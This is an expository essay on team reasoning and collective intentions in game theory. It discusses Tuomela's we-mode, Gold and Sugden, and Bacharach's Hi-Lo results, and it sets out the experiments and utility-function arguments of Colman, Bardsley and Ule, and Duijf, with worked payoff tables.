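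Collectivity adds the least. If every member privately wants the clubhouse painted, painting it satisfies them all, just as it does in the we-mode. Tuomela replies with the example of a group that wants to build a bridge. In the we-mode there is a single goal, which each member accepts as "ours". In the I-mode each member has a goal of building the bridge together, and the group's goal is constructed from these. The members think about the goal differently in the two modes, but building the bridge satisfies everyone in either case, and Tuomela largely concedes this for simple examples.

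The argument about group reasons is stronger. If the club decides to mend the roof instead, its members acquire a reason to mend the roof, even if their private wants haven't changed. But a helper whose private aim is to further whatever goal the club has would help mend it too. The difference is that she follows the club's decision because she wants to help the club, while a we-mode member follows it because it is what "we" have decided.

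Tuomela also argues that a group can outlast its members. The club can stay committed to painting the clubhouse while people leave and others join, so its commitment cannot be defined as the commitments of Ann, Ben and some others. This rules out a definition that lists particular people, but the attitudes of whoever belongs to the club at the time could still explain its commitment. A queue can also survive a complete change of people, and nobody thinks queues are therefore irreducible to the people in them.

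Collective commitment makes the most practical difference, because a member who needs permission to leave is less likely to quit than a helper who can leave whenever she likes. Tuomela adds that this difference may disappear if the helpers have made a binding agreement. He therefore relies mainly on game theory to show that the we-mode and the pro-group I-mode can lead to different actions.

### Adopting the group's goal in Hi-Lo

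In *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning*, Hakli, Miller and Tuomela (2010) argue that Bacharach's mathematical results support the irreducibility of the we-mode. They compare two ways of reasoning about Hi-Lo, and Tuomela reproduces the comparison in his response to Ludwig. Let group utility be the sum of the two players' payoffs. In the station example, it is 4 if Ann and Ben meet in the café, 2 if they meet on the platform and 0 if they miss each other.

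In the we-mode, Ann reasons:

1. We intend to maximise group utility.
2. (High, High) is the only profile that maximises it.

*So I will do my part, which is High.*

In the pro-group I-mode, she reasons:

1. Ben and I each intend to maximise group utility.
2. If he chooses High, I maximise it by choosing High.
3. If he chooses Low, I maximise it by choosing Low.

*So I will do what?*

The pro-group Ann wants exactly what the we-mode Ann wants, but she can't derive an action from her premises. The two altruists who each cared about the other's payoff had the same problem. If this is right, adopting the group's goal is not enough to make someone reason as a member of the group.

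Ludwig objects that the two arguments are inconsistent. If (High, High) is the only profile that maximises group utility, then Ann cannot maximise it by choosing Low. Once we correct this, he thinks, the problem disappears. Ann and Ben both want to maximise group utility, and each knows that the other does, so each knows to choose High. If several profiles maximised group utility, the we-mode would not help either.

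Tuomela's corrected premise is that if Ben chooses Low, Ann's choosing Low gives the highest group utility *still achievable*. This is true because the best she can then do for the pair is to join him on the platform.

The repaired argument does end in an impasse, and Ludwig's shortcut avoids it only by having Ann switch to team reasoning. Ann knows that the café is the best place for the pair, so it seems perverse of her not to go. But if she goes for that reason, she moves from "this profile is best for us" to "I should do my part in it". She can't take that step in best-reply reasoning, where she considers only what her own action will achieve, given Ben's. Hakli and colleagues are therefore right that a shared goal is not enough. Ludwig is also right that people who have one can easily both get to the café, but they do so by changing how they reason.

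This change does not require the three marks of the we-mode. Two strangers in the station could both reason from the best profile without having accepted a goal together or needing permission to give it up. Tuomela relies mainly on a theorem of Bacharach's that compares players who act as a team with players who have the team's goal but choose individually. When everyone is certain to take part, (High, High) is the only equilibrium for the team, but the individual choosers also have one at (Low, Low). Group reasons, collectivity and collective commitment do not appear in the theorem, and Tuomela grants that it equally supports other kinds of group reasoning that lack some or all of them.

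Tuomela lets we-mode members trust each other to do their parts, while his pro-group reasoners may not know each other and cannot make agreements. This difference doesn't bias the comparison much in Hi-Lo, because the pro-group reasoners would still be stuck even with common knowledge that both are rational and want to maximise group utility. The we-mode members depend more on trust. If Ann isn't sure that Ben is thinking as a member of the pair, she has to estimate how likely that is, as in Bacharach's model with the probability *w*.

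Whether the argument applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the payoffs. In that game, a pro-group Ann is in the same position as an altruist who gives both players' payoffs equal weight. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, she cooperates, just as she would in the we-mode if the group wanted the highest total. With payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, she faces a version of Hi-Lo and again can't tell which option to choose. Tuomela claims only that the two modes lead to different recommendations in some cases, and Hi-Lo is enough to show that.

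He also accepts that individualistic reasoning can sometimes predict and explain behaviour equally well if we add assumptions about the people involved, such as that they keep their agreements. He distinguishes several meanings of "irreducible". It might mean that we can't define group attitudes in terms of individual ones, that groups have properties none of their members have, or that reasoning as a group leads to different equilibria. The argument from Hi-Lo supports only the claim about equilibria, and even that is disputed. Hein Duijf's *Beyond team-directed reasoning* shows that reasoning directed at the team's goal recommends the same actions as one kind of I-mode intention with suitable preferences, and that pro-group intentions sometimes secure cooperation where team-directed reasoning fails.

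Hakli and colleagues also argue, independently of this dispute, that standard game theory and Bacharach's theory both give too little attention to the stage at which people share information before they decide. They propose a model of we-reasoning in stages. This seems right about Ann and Ben's evening out, where a short conversation would have helped more than a better rule for choosing a profile.

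### Are collective intentions the ones that team reasoning produces?

Gold and Sugden propose that an intention is collective because of the reasoning that led to it, so they think the search for a special ingredient in we-intentions started in the wrong place. In Hawk–Dove, Ann reasons that she will get 3 by playing hawk and 2 by playing dove, and that she prefers 3 to 2. She doesn't reason about the group, so her intention is individual even though it fits perfectly with Ben's.

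People can therefore do the same thing with either kind of intention. Ann and Ben's intentions are individual if each goes to the café because High is the better choice against a partner equally likely to choose either action, and collective if they go because they have worked out that (High, High) is best for the pair. The proposal also gives some content to Searle's claim that the "we" is primitive, because we cannot remove the group from the reasoning without losing the conclusion. It may also apply to young children, who cooperate before they know much about other minds. Gold reports that Pacherie prefers Bacharach's theory to Bratman's and Gilbert's for this reason.

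In his 2009 reply to Gold and Sugden, Tuomela objected that some collective intentions arise spontaneously. For example, if a pram starts rolling down a slope, two passers-by might each grab a side and stop it together. They seem to intend to stop it together, but neither has compared the combinations of actions open to them.

Gold answers that the reasoning need not be conscious. Economists attribute reasoning to people by working out what would make sense of their choices, and cognitive scientists distinguish what a system computes from the steps it takes to compute it. On her view, which Bacharach shared, team reasoning describes the goal and the logic behind what people do together, though they may be unable to report it.

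This is a good answer to the objection about the pram, but it makes the original distinction harder to draw. Both pairs of people in Gold and Sugden's example went to the café, and Gold and Sugden distinguished them by how they had reasoned. If the reasoning is only a reconstruction that fits what people did, either kind of reasoning fits both pairs. The distinction still holds if unconscious team reasoning is a real process that would affect what people did in other circumstances. A passer-by who was team reasoning might have let go of her side and run round to block the wheels if she had seen that the other had a firm grip, because that would have been the best combination of actions. Someone who had grabbed the pram without regard to the other person would probably have just held on.

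Gold's *Team reasoning and spontaneous collective intentions* considers another solution. People can act intentionally without having formed an intention, as when a driver swerves to miss a cyclist. The passers-by might likewise be acting intentionally as a pair, without having a collective intention for team reasoning to explain. But individuals plausibly have spontaneous intentions too, and individual reasoning is supposed to be a special case of team reasoning. A theory with no room for spontaneous intentions would therefore have trouble explaining even the actions of people who act alone.

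The proposal is harder to apply to plans that a group has simply adopted. Suppose the sailing club's committee has chosen a wet weekend in November for the painting, and every member can see that the spring would be better. Ann turns up anyway, because this is what the club is doing and the window frames are her part. She could be team reasoning if she thinks it best for the club that members follow the committee's decisions, even poor ones. But she may not have considered whether that is best, or might doubt that it is. On Tuomela's account she is still acting in the we-mode, because her reason for turning up is that the club has accepted the plan, whether or not it was the best one.

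## Do people reason as teams in experiments?

To find out whether people reason as teams, experimenters need games in which team reasoning and individual reasoning lead to different choices. A club member might paint the window frames for the club's reasons or for her own, and her behavior would look the same either way.

Hi-Lo, the game that did most to inspire the theory, doesn't meet this requirement. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports experiments that included Hi-Lo tasks, and by Gold's count 54 of 56 people chose High. Team reasoners would choose High, but so would people who think their partner is picking at random, because High then pays more on average. Perfectly rational players could not consistently think this about each other, but ordinary people may.

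Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is also poor evidence of team reasoning. Gold and Sugden put the usual rate between 40 and 50 per cent when people play once for money, but the cooperators may care how much their partner earns, or dislike unequal outcomes. Strengthening people's sense of being a group would not show whether they reason as a team. Gold points out that people who identify with a group also tend to like its other members more and expect more cooperation from them, and either could make them cooperate without team reasoning.

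Coordination games in which both players always get the same amount avoid part of this problem, because caring about the partner's money then makes no difference. But people already do so well in Hi-Lo that they have little room to improve, so experimenters have had to make coordination harder.

### Thinking a few steps ahead

The main rival to team reasoning is cognitive hierarchy theory, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they think. Level-0 players choose at random or, in some versions, whatever catches their eye. Level-1 players assume that everyone else is at level 0 and make the best reply. Level-2 players make the best reply to people at the lower levels, and so on. According to Gold and Colman, level 1 is the most common in experiments, followed by level 2.

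If level-0 players choose at random, the theory explains Hi-Lo but does not easily explain the Stag Hunt, a game named after an example of Rousseau's. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone.

| | Ben: stag | Ben: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Ann: hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Against a random partner, Ann can expect 4.5 from hunting the stag and 7.5 from hunting a hare, so at level 1 she chooses the hare. At level 2 she expects Ben to do the same, and her best reply is again the hare. A team reasoner hunts the stag. *Explaining Strategic Coordination* (Colman, Pulford and Lawrence, 2014) cites an earlier Stag Hunt experiment in which 79 per cent of people chose the stag. With the payoffs in the table, even that rate would not make the stag the more profitable choice, because Ann would need to be more than seven-eighths sure that Ben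 would hunt it too. But if she cared about his payoff as much as her own, she would need to be only three-eighths sure.

The theory also assumes that every player above level 0 thinks everyone else reasons less deeply than she does. This is an odd assumption, since most of these players must be wrong. Some people may think this way, but Colman and colleagues doubt that it is common.

### Expecting others to choose as we do

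The psychologist Joachim Krueger explains coordination by social projection, the tendency to expect others to act as we do. Suppose Ann has no idea what Ben will do in Hi-Lo and starts with even odds. If she treats her own choice as a sample of one, Laplace's rule of succession raises the chance that Ben makes the same choice to two thirds. With payoffs of 2 for matching on High and 1 for matching on Low, High is then worth 4/3 to her and Low 2/3, so she chooses High. Projection can also produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, Ann expects to do better by cooperating if she thinks the chance that Ben will match her choice is above two thirds.

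Most decision theorists regard this as a mistake, because Ann's choice is at best a sign of what Ben will do and cannot affect it. Colman and colleagues accept that some people make this mistake, but they object that Ann usually has much better evidence about Ben than a single choice of her own, such as her past experience of other people. They add that she has to choose before her choice can be evidence of anything, and that it is unclear why merely imagining choosing High or Low should give her evidence about Ben.

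Krueger has also objected that team reasoning revives the fallacy that groups have minds. This doesn't apply to Gold and Sugden's version, in which Ann does all the reasoning in her own head. His more serious complaint is that the experiments by Colman's group do not uniquely support team reasoning. In *Multi-Heuristic Strategy Choice* (2014), Colman, Pulford and Lawrence reply to a later comment of his. They deny that projection can adequately explain coordination, or that anything like it underlies team reasoning.

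Colman and his co-authors have a rival theory, strong Stackelberg reasoning, named after an economist's model of leaders and followers. Ann chooses as if Ben could foresee her choice and would make his best reply to it, though she needn't believe that he can foresee it. In Hi-Lo she would get 2 from High and 1 from Low, so she chooses High, and in the Stag Hunt she chooses the stag for the same reason. In the Prisoner's Dilemma she defects, because Ben's best reply to either action is to defect. The theory makes a prediction only when the choices it recommends to the two players form a Nash equilibrium.

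### When the best outcome is not an equilibrium

In *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) tested team reasoning with games whose only Nash equilibrium is worse for both players than some other outcome. The 81 participants, mostly undergraduates, first read four short stories. In each story, they chose one of five ways to assign money to themselves and an unknown partner. Each person received what they had assigned to themselves plus what their partner had assigned to them.

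In a story about collecting for charity, one option gave the chooser £5 and the partner £6, and another gave the chooser £6 and the partner £4. A selfish person chooses the second option, whatever the partner does. But two people get £11 each if they both choose the generous option, and £10 each if they both choose the selfish one. Of the participants, 59 per cent chose the generous option and 35 per cent chose the selfish one.

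In a story about a prize draw, the generous option was the same, but the selfish one gave the partner only £2. Two selfish people would now get £8 each, so the pair had more to gain from generosity. Yet only 23 per cent chose the generous option, and 54 per cent chose the selfish one. This fits Bacharach's view that people's choices depend on how they see a problem as well as on its payoffs, but a story about charity may simply make people kinder.

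In *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory*, Sugden (2008) objects that these games can't separate team reasoning from a prosocial attitude. In the charity story, the generous option adds £11 to the pair's total and the selfish one adds £10, regardless of what the partner does. Someone who cares equally about both people's earnings can therefore choose the generous option without thinking about the partner's choice.

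The same participants then played five games without a story. In each game there were three options, which we can call X, Y and Z. Both players do best as a pair if they both choose X, but the only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose Z. One of the games had these payoffs in pounds:

| | Ben: X | Ben: Y | Ben: Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: X** | 8, 8 | 5, 9 | 5, 5 |
| **Ann: Y** | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 5, 9 |
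| **Ann: Z** | 5, 5 | 9, 5 | 6, 6 |

In each of the five games, more than half of the participants chose X, and in three of them X's lead over Z was statistically significant. Standard game theory clearly explains these choices poorly. Sugden thinks the most credible explanation is that some people reasoned as a team while others reasoned as cognitive hierarchy theory describes.

We can check this idea against the published percentages. In the game above, X pays 6 on average against a random partner, Y pays 7 and Z pays about 6.7, so a level-1 player chooses Y. A level-2 player expects their partner to choose Y and so chooses Z, while a team reasoner chooses X. In the experiment, 53 per cent of players chose X, 32 per cent chose Y and 15 per cent chose Z. For this check, we assume that these are the shares of team reasoners, level-1 players and level-2 players, and that they stay the same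 in the other four games.

| Game | Level-1 choice | Level-2 choice | Expected X / Y / Z (%) | Observed X / Y / Z (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Z | Z | 53 / 0 / 47 | 57 / 4 / 40 |
| 3 | X or Y | Y | 69 / 31 / 0 | 56 / 40 / 5 |
| 4 | X | Z | 85 / 0 / 15 | 86 / 6 / 7 |
| 5 | Z | Z | 53 / 0 / 47 | 54 / 0 / 46 |

In game 3, X and Y do equally well against a random partner, so the table assumes that level-1 players split evenly between them. The fit is good for such a simple calculation, particularly in game 4, where X is also the level-1 choice and its share rises to 86 per cent.

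However, the calculation treats everyone who chose X as a team reasoner unless they did so through level-1 thinking. Projection also favours X, because in all five games two people who make the same choice do best if that choice is X. So does altruism, if Ann cares equally about both payoffs and expects Ben to choose X. Between 76 and 88 per cent of those who chose X expected their partner to choose it too. Given that expectation, they could have earned more by choosing something else, so they were not simply trying to maximise their own money. But team reasoners, altruists and people who project their own choices would all have reported the same expectation.

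### When the best outcome is unequal

Projection makes no clear prediction when the players' positions differ, because the same choice can then mean different things for each player. Colman and colleagues used twelve games in their 2014 experiments, and the players' positions differed in eleven. Each player had three options in eight of the games and four options in the rest. In the four-option games, level 1, level 2, strong Stackelberg reasoning and team reasoning each predicted a different choice.

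The predictions differ in the first game. Option B had the highest average payoff for the participant, so a level-1 player would choose it. Option A was best if the partner could anticipate the choice and reply to it. Option C was the participant's part in the outcome with the highest total payoff, 2 for the participant and 5 for the partner. Of 68 participants, 28 chose B, 25 chose A and 15 chose C.

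The experimenters repeated the study with 59 new participants. Across both experiments, they estimated how often people's choices followed each way of reasoning, dividing the credit when two theories predicted the same choice:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 37–46% | 46–50% |
| Strong Stackelberg reasoning | 31–36% | 17–19% |
| Team reasoning | 13–20% | 26–27% |

Colman and colleagues conclude that all three play a part, and that team reasoning matters more in larger games because it is easy. A team reasoner only has to find the cell with the highest total. But someone choosing at random among four options would pick the team's option 25 per cent of the time, so a rate of 26 or 27 per cent is very weak evidence that anyone was team reasoning.

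The result is also weak evidence that nobody reasoned as a team, because the experimenters assumed that a team wants the highest total. In the first game, both players would get 3 if both chose A. A team that cared about fairness could easily prefer this to 2 for one and 5 for the other. Its members would then have chosen A, which the experimenters counted as strong Stackelberg reasoning. In the game where the players' positions did not differ, 35 per cent chose the team's option, compared with 12 to 22 per cent in the other three-option games where only team reasoning predicted a choice. This hints that fairness mattered, but a difference based on a single game could easily be chance.

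After the last game, participants rated eight possible reasons for their choices. They gave high ratings to reasons associated with team reasoning and strong Stackelberg reasoning, but in the first experiment the most popular was avoiding the worst payoff. That rule often leads to the same option as level-1 reasoning but requires much less arithmetic. In the first experiment 79 per cent of participants said they had used more than one reason in the same game, as did 88 per cent in the second. Some had started with strong Stackelberg reasoning and then switched to something simpler. Pulford and Colman (2014) found that people also tend to abandon strong Stackelberg reasoning when it leads to small payoffs. These reports suggest that sorting people into fixed types is too simple, though people asked about a dozen games at once may not remember exactly how they made each choice.

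Marco Faillo, Alessandra Smerilli and Sugden compared team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy theory in simpler games with unequal payoffs, in which players get nothing unless they choose the same option. Suppose the options are worth these amounts if Ann and Ben match:

| Both choose | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 9 |
| Right | 9 | 10 |
| Middle | 9 | 9 |

At level 1, Ann chooses Left and Ben chooses Right, so they fail to match. At level 2, each expects the other to be at level 1, so Ann chooses Right and Ben chooses Left, and they fail to match again. Team reasoners would like to match on Left or Right, but if nothing else distinguishes those two options, they have no way to agree on one. Middle is the only option without a counterpart, so they can both work out that they should choose it. This is demanding, because matching on either Left or Right would be better for one of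 them and no worse for the other.

Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden ran two similar experiments. Gold considers them together with two other sets of coordination experiments and finds the results mixed and hard to explain with any single theory.

### Choosing the same number

Players can also coordinate when every match pays the same. If Ann and Ben win a prize for naming the same whole number, they can't use the payoffs to choose one. Cognitive hierarchy theorists can assume that level-0 players name whatever number comes to mind. A level-1 player then names the number she thinks most people would name. Team reasoners look for a rule that would work if both followed it, such as choosing the smallest positive number.

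These theories predict different choices when the number that comes to mind most often is not the easiest one to agree on. In experiments by Mehta and others in the 1990s, people trying to match a partner most often chose 1, while people free to name any number most often chose a different one. Bardsley and colleagues found similar differences. In some of their tasks, people trying to match a partner also chose differently from people guessing what others would pick, although a level-1 player should choose the same way in both cases. Overall, though, their two experiments disagreed, with one strongly supporting team reasoning and the other supporting cognitive hierarchy theory.

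Some results that seem to favour team reasoning depend on how people describe their options to themselves. In one task, two people were paid only if they picked the same option out of four. Three of the options paid 10 and the fourth paid 9. The most common choice was the 9, which is sensible for a team because two people who both aim for a 10 have only a one in three chance of matching. A level-1 player who expects each option to come up equally often should choose a 10, which is worth 2.5 on average, compared with 2.25 for the 9.

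But Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, point out that a player may see only two options, "a 10" and "the 9". If she thinks her partner is equally likely to choose either, she can expect 4.5 from choosing the 9 and less than 2 from choosing a 10. The same applies when people have to choose the same car as their partner from Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar. Ford was the most common choice, which both theories can explain if people see the options as one ordinary car and three luxury ones.

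### A game that punishes caution and boldness differently

To get around this problem, Bardsley and Ule used a game devised by the economist Herbert Gintis, a critic of team reasoning. Each player chooses a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each wins that amount, but if they differ, each loses the larger of the two. Both players always win or lose the same amount, so altruism doesn't change the game.

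If Ben chooses at random, Ann will probably lose money whatever she does, and large numbers are especially dangerous:

| Ann's number | If Ben matches it | Average if Ben chooses at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −5.3 |
| 2 | 2 | −5.2 |
| 3 | 3 | −5.2 |
| 5 | 5 | −5.5 |
| 10 | 10 | −8.0 |

Players at level 1 and above should therefore choose 2 or 3, while a team reasoner should choose 10. Gintis thought team reasoning would fail completely in this game, but he had not tested this.

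Bardsley and Ule had each participant play two versions of the game. In the first, both players chose freely. In the second, a computer chose one player's number at random, and the other player knew this. The player whose number came from the computer still won or lost money, so both versions involved two people with something at stake. The comparison shows whether people treat a human partner as if he were choosing at random.

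They found that the most common behaviour fitted team reasoning but not best replies to a partner who chose at random, though team reasoning could not account for everyone. They also tried more complicated games, in which people might doubt that their partners could work out the best outcome. In these games, a few participants did seem to be guarding against a partner who chose at random.

This is the clearest evidence against the idea that people coordinate by treating each other's choices as random. It supports team reasoning less decisively. If Ben could anticipate Ann's number, his best reply would be to match it, so strong Stackelberg reasoning also leads her to choose 10. Projection does too, if she thinks Ben will match her at least half the time and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other numbers. If level-0 players aim for the largest prize, level-1 players will also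 choose 10.

### Changing how people see the group

Bacharach and Gerardo Guerra took a different approach in a small pilot study. If people choose High only because its larger payoff catches their eye, then making Low more eye-catching should draw them away from High. For example, an experimenter could name the options after flowers, call the lower-paying one "rose", and tell participants that most people in earlier experiments had chosen "rose". If many people then chose Low, the experimenter could test whether making them feel more like a group brought them back to High.

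According to Gold, a design of this sort gave modest support to team reasoning. It has the advantage of changing how people see the group while keeping the payoffs and labels the same. An individual reasoner who believes that most people choose "rose" should choose it herself, whatever she feels about her partner. But feeling like part of a group may also change what she expects. If she now expects her partner to choose High, best-reply reasoning is enough for her to choose it too. The experimenter would have to measure her expectations as well as her choice, and even then she might expect High because she worked out what would be best for the pair.

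### A mixture, or something weaker

Sugden explains the 2008 results by supposing that some people reason as a team and others don't. The reports from 2014 suggest that one person can also mix methods within a single game. Both ideas are plausible, but a mixture can fit almost any set of results if the theorist can choose new proportions for each game. The proportions from one 2008 game fit most of the other 2008 games well, but they would not fit most of the 2014 games. In ten of the twelve games in the first 2014 experiment, about a third of participants or fewer chose their part of the outcome with the highest total payoff. In the other two, half or more did, but strong Stackelberg reasoning predicted the same choice.

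The difference may arise because people team reason less when the players' positions differ or the game is complicated. Or people may team reason just as much, but for a team that wants something other than the highest total payoff. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, because the experimenters assumed a particular team payoff when they inferred team reasoning from people's choices.

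The safer conclusion is that many people do their part to reach the outcome that is best for both players, at least when that outcome is easy to find and treats both alike. They do this even when it is a poor reply to a partner who chooses at random, and sometimes when they could earn more by exploiting what they expect their partner to do. Team reasoning predicts these choices, but the choices alone don't show whether people reached them by asking "what should we do?".

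Researchers could use Bardsley and Ule's computer in a Prisoner's Dilemma to test whether altruism fully explains cooperation. The computer would choose Ben's action at random and Ann would know this, but Ben would still receive his payoff. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an altruist who cares equally about both of them would keep cooperating. Someone who had relied on projection would have no reason to expect the computer's choice to match hers, and on Sugden's theory a team reasoner would have no assurance that Ben was doing his part. A sharp fall in cooperation would therefore show that altruism was not the whole explanation, although people who cooperate only to return a kindness might stop too. Bacharach's team reasoner might keep cooperating, since she could still do what was best for the pair given the computer's choice, and the experiment would then not distinguish her from the altruist.

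## Can an individual utility function reproduce team reasoning?

An experiment can compare team reasoning only with rival explanations that someone has thought of. Even if altruism and social projection both failed to explain why people choose High, some other individual motive might succeed. Whether *any* individual utility function could reproduce a team reasoner's choices is a mathematical question. Such functions exist for a broad class of games, but they are odd, and theorists disagree about what their existence shows.

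### Giving each player the team's payoffs

The obvious function to try is the team's own. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0 from the worked example of circumspect team reasoning. Suppose that Ann and Ben each want only the average payoff to be as high as possible, but that each still asks "what should I do?". Gold and Sugden show that they now face this game:

| | Ben: cooperate | Ben: defect |
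|---|---|---|
| **Ann: cooperate** | 8, 8 | 5, 5 |
| **Ann: defect** | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |

Ann no longer gains by defecting when Ben cooperates, since 8 is more than 5. But if she expects Ben to defect, she does best for the pair by defecting too, since 6 is more than 5. The Prisoner's Dilemma has become a version of Hi-Lo, and the players can't use best-reply reasoning to choose between its two equilibria.

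Gold calls such people benefactors, because they have taken on the team's payoffs but still reason as individuals. Bacharach proved in 1999 that whatever is best for a team is an equilibrium for benefactors, but that benefactors can have other equilibria too. If a profile is best for the team, nobody can improve on it by changing her own action. But two people may be able to improve together on a profile that neither can improve alone, as when both defect here.

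Gold and Sugden conclude that both the agent and the payoffs have to change. Most economists explaining cooperation change only the payoffs. They follow Binmore's advice to choose payoffs that describe what the players really care about, and then assume ordinary best-reply reasoning. In the 1970s, for example, the economist Amartya Sen proposed that a person can act on a moral ranking of outcomes instead of her egoistic one. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that someone who recognises a social norm prefers to follow it, provided that enough others follow it and enough expect her to.

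Payoff transformations of this kind can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. According to Gold, though, they tend to work by making it less attractive for one player to cooperate while the other defects, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. A theory that uses these transformations can still predict cooperation if Ann thinks Ben is likely enough to cooperate, but it then needs an explanation of why she thinks so.

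### Why the standard models do not rule out Low

Team reasoning theorists have argued that no credible payoff transformation can reproduce what team reasoning recommends. In *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning*, Duijf (2021) calls this the incompatibility claim and aims to refute it, but he first presents results that support it.

He distinguishes a *material game*, whose payoffs are money or other goods, from a *motivational game*, whose payoffs describe what the players care about. A payoff transformation turns the material game into the motivational one. Suppose the material payoffs in Hi-Lo are 2, 1 and 0. A transformation removes the equilibrium at (Low, Low) only if it makes at least one player want to switch to High while the other stays at Low. In the station example, Ann or Ben would have to prefer waiting alone in the café to meeting on the platform.

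The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are the ones who get less. With two players, Ann's utility is

her payoff − α × (how far she is behind Ben) − β × (how far she is ahead of him),

where β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α. This explains why people turn down mean offers. Suppose one person proposes to keep £8 and give the other £2, and the other can either accept or leave both with nothing. Accepting gives her 2 − 6α, so she refuses if α is above one third. The model can also explain cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, defecting on a cooperator gives Ann 10 − 10β, so she would rather cooperate if β is above 0.2. Mutual defection survives, however, because she gets 6 from defecting on a defector and −10α from cooperating with one.

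In Hi-Lo, the players always get the same amount as each other, so Ann's utilities equal her material payoffs whatever α and β are, and (Low, Low) is still an equilibrium. Duijf shows that this equilibrium remains under any theory on which people prefer more for everyone when comparing two outcomes that each give all players the same amount.

Psychologists who study *social value orientation* give each player one weight for her own payoff and another for the other player's. An individualist has weights of 1 and 0, an altruist 0 and 1, a cooperator 1 and 1, and a competitor 1 and −1. Some versions add Fehr and Schmidt's two terms. In Hi-Lo the players always get the same payoff, so those terms make no difference, and Ann's utility is that payoff times the sum of her weights. No weights keep (High, High) as an equilibrium and remove (Low, Low). If the sum is positive, Ann wants to match Ben's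 choice, whichever it is. If it is zero, she doesn't care what either of them chooses. If it is negative, she wants to choose differently from Ben, so neither (High, High) nor (Low, Low) is an equilibrium.

In 1993, the economist Matthew Rabin proposed in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* that people want to repay kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. How kind Ben is to Ann depends on how much he gives her compared with what he could have given her, taking her action as fixed. Someone who proposes the £8–£2 split is unkind if he could have proposed an even one.

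When Ann and Ben are both on the platform, each gives the other a payoff of 1 by staying and would give 0 by leaving. Neither has any unkindness to punish, and neither could help the other by going to the café. Rabin proved that a Nash equilibrium always survives in his theory if each player is already doing as much as possible for the other. He also found that when the material stakes are small, the equilibria include, roughly speaking, outcomes in which each player harms the other as much as possible. So at low stakes Ann and Ben might also miss each other out of spite, which gives them more equilibria to choose between.

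Rabin's theory has trouble with Hi-Lo because it measures Ann's kindness by varying her action while holding Ben's fixed. Ann and Ben can move from (Low, Low) to (High, High) only if both change their actions, so the comparison never includes the higher payoffs of (High, High). Duijf's proof extends to other theories that measure kindness this way.

### Caring about one's part

Duijf infers that a successful transformation must give people something to care about besides equality and reciprocity. He proposes that they care about the group actions in which they take part. Ann's utility is then

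γ × (her material payoff) + δ × (the best team payoff compatible with her own action),

where neither weight is negative. The part multiplied by δ doesn't depend on what Ben actually does. If Ann goes to the café, the best the pair could achieve is 2, and if she goes to the platform, it is 1. Her utilities in Hi-Lo are therefore:

| | Ben: High | Ben: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: High** | 2γ + 2δ | 2δ |
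| **Ann: Low** | δ | γ + δ |

If Ben is in the café, Ann prefers to be there too. If he is on the platform, she prefers the café when 2δ > γ + δ, that is, when δ > γ. High is then better for her whatever Ben does, and (High, High) is the only Nash equilibrium. Only one of them needs to care this much about taking part. If Ann does and Ben knows it, he can expect her in the café and go there to meet her.

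Duijf applies the same function to the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and takes the team payoff to be the sum of the players' payoffs. If Ann cooperates, the pair can still get 6, but if she defects, they can get at most 4. Cooperating lowers her material payoff by 1 whatever Ben does, so she cooperates if 2δ is greater than γ.

With payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, cooperating raises the best possible total from 12 to 16, but it lowers Ann's own payoff by 2 if Ben cooperates and by 6 if he defects. She cooperates whatever Ben does only if δ is more than one and a half times γ. If δ is between half of γ and one and a half times γ, each player wants to do whatever the other does, and the game again has two equilibria.

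Duijf sets γ to zero for his general theorem. Suppose that everyone belongs to the team and that one profile is best for it. Ann can keep that profile possible only by doing her part, so her part has a higher utility than any other action, whatever the others do. The same is true of every player, so the best profile is the only equilibrium. Ordinary best-reply reasoning therefore leads each person to the action they would choose by team reasoning.

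The theorem assumes that Ann considers only the *best* result compatible with her action. Duijf mentions that she could instead add up the team payoffs of all the compatible profiles, which amounts to treating the others' choices as random. In Gintis's number game, she would then choose 2 or 3, whereas a team reasoner would choose 10.

### Colman's reply

The psychologist Andrew Colman (2024), in *Team reasoning cannot be viewed as a payoff transformation*, accepts Duijf's proofs but rejects his interpretation of them. In the article, which first appeared online in 2022, he argues that nobody had ever doubted that some set of payoffs could produce the same choices as team reasoning. It is too easy to construct one. Take any theory that predicts a particular profile, and pay every player 1 if everyone acts as predicted and 0 otherwise. If the theory predicts (High, High), the game becomes:

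| | Ben: High | Ben: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: High** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: Low** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The method works just as well for implausible theories. Suppose someone claims that people always choose the option whose name comes last in the alphabet. This theory predicts (Low, Low) in Hi-Lo, and we can reproduce that prediction by assigning a utility of 1 to (Low, Low) and 0 to every other outcome. This would not be evidence that the theory is about what people want.

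In the transformed game, (Low, Low) is a Nash equilibrium as well as (High, High), so Colman is wrong to state that (High, High) is the only one. If both players choose Low, each gets 0, and a player who switches to High alone still gets 0. With three or more players, there are many such equilibria, because once two people depart from the prediction, nobody can raise the payoff above 0 alone.

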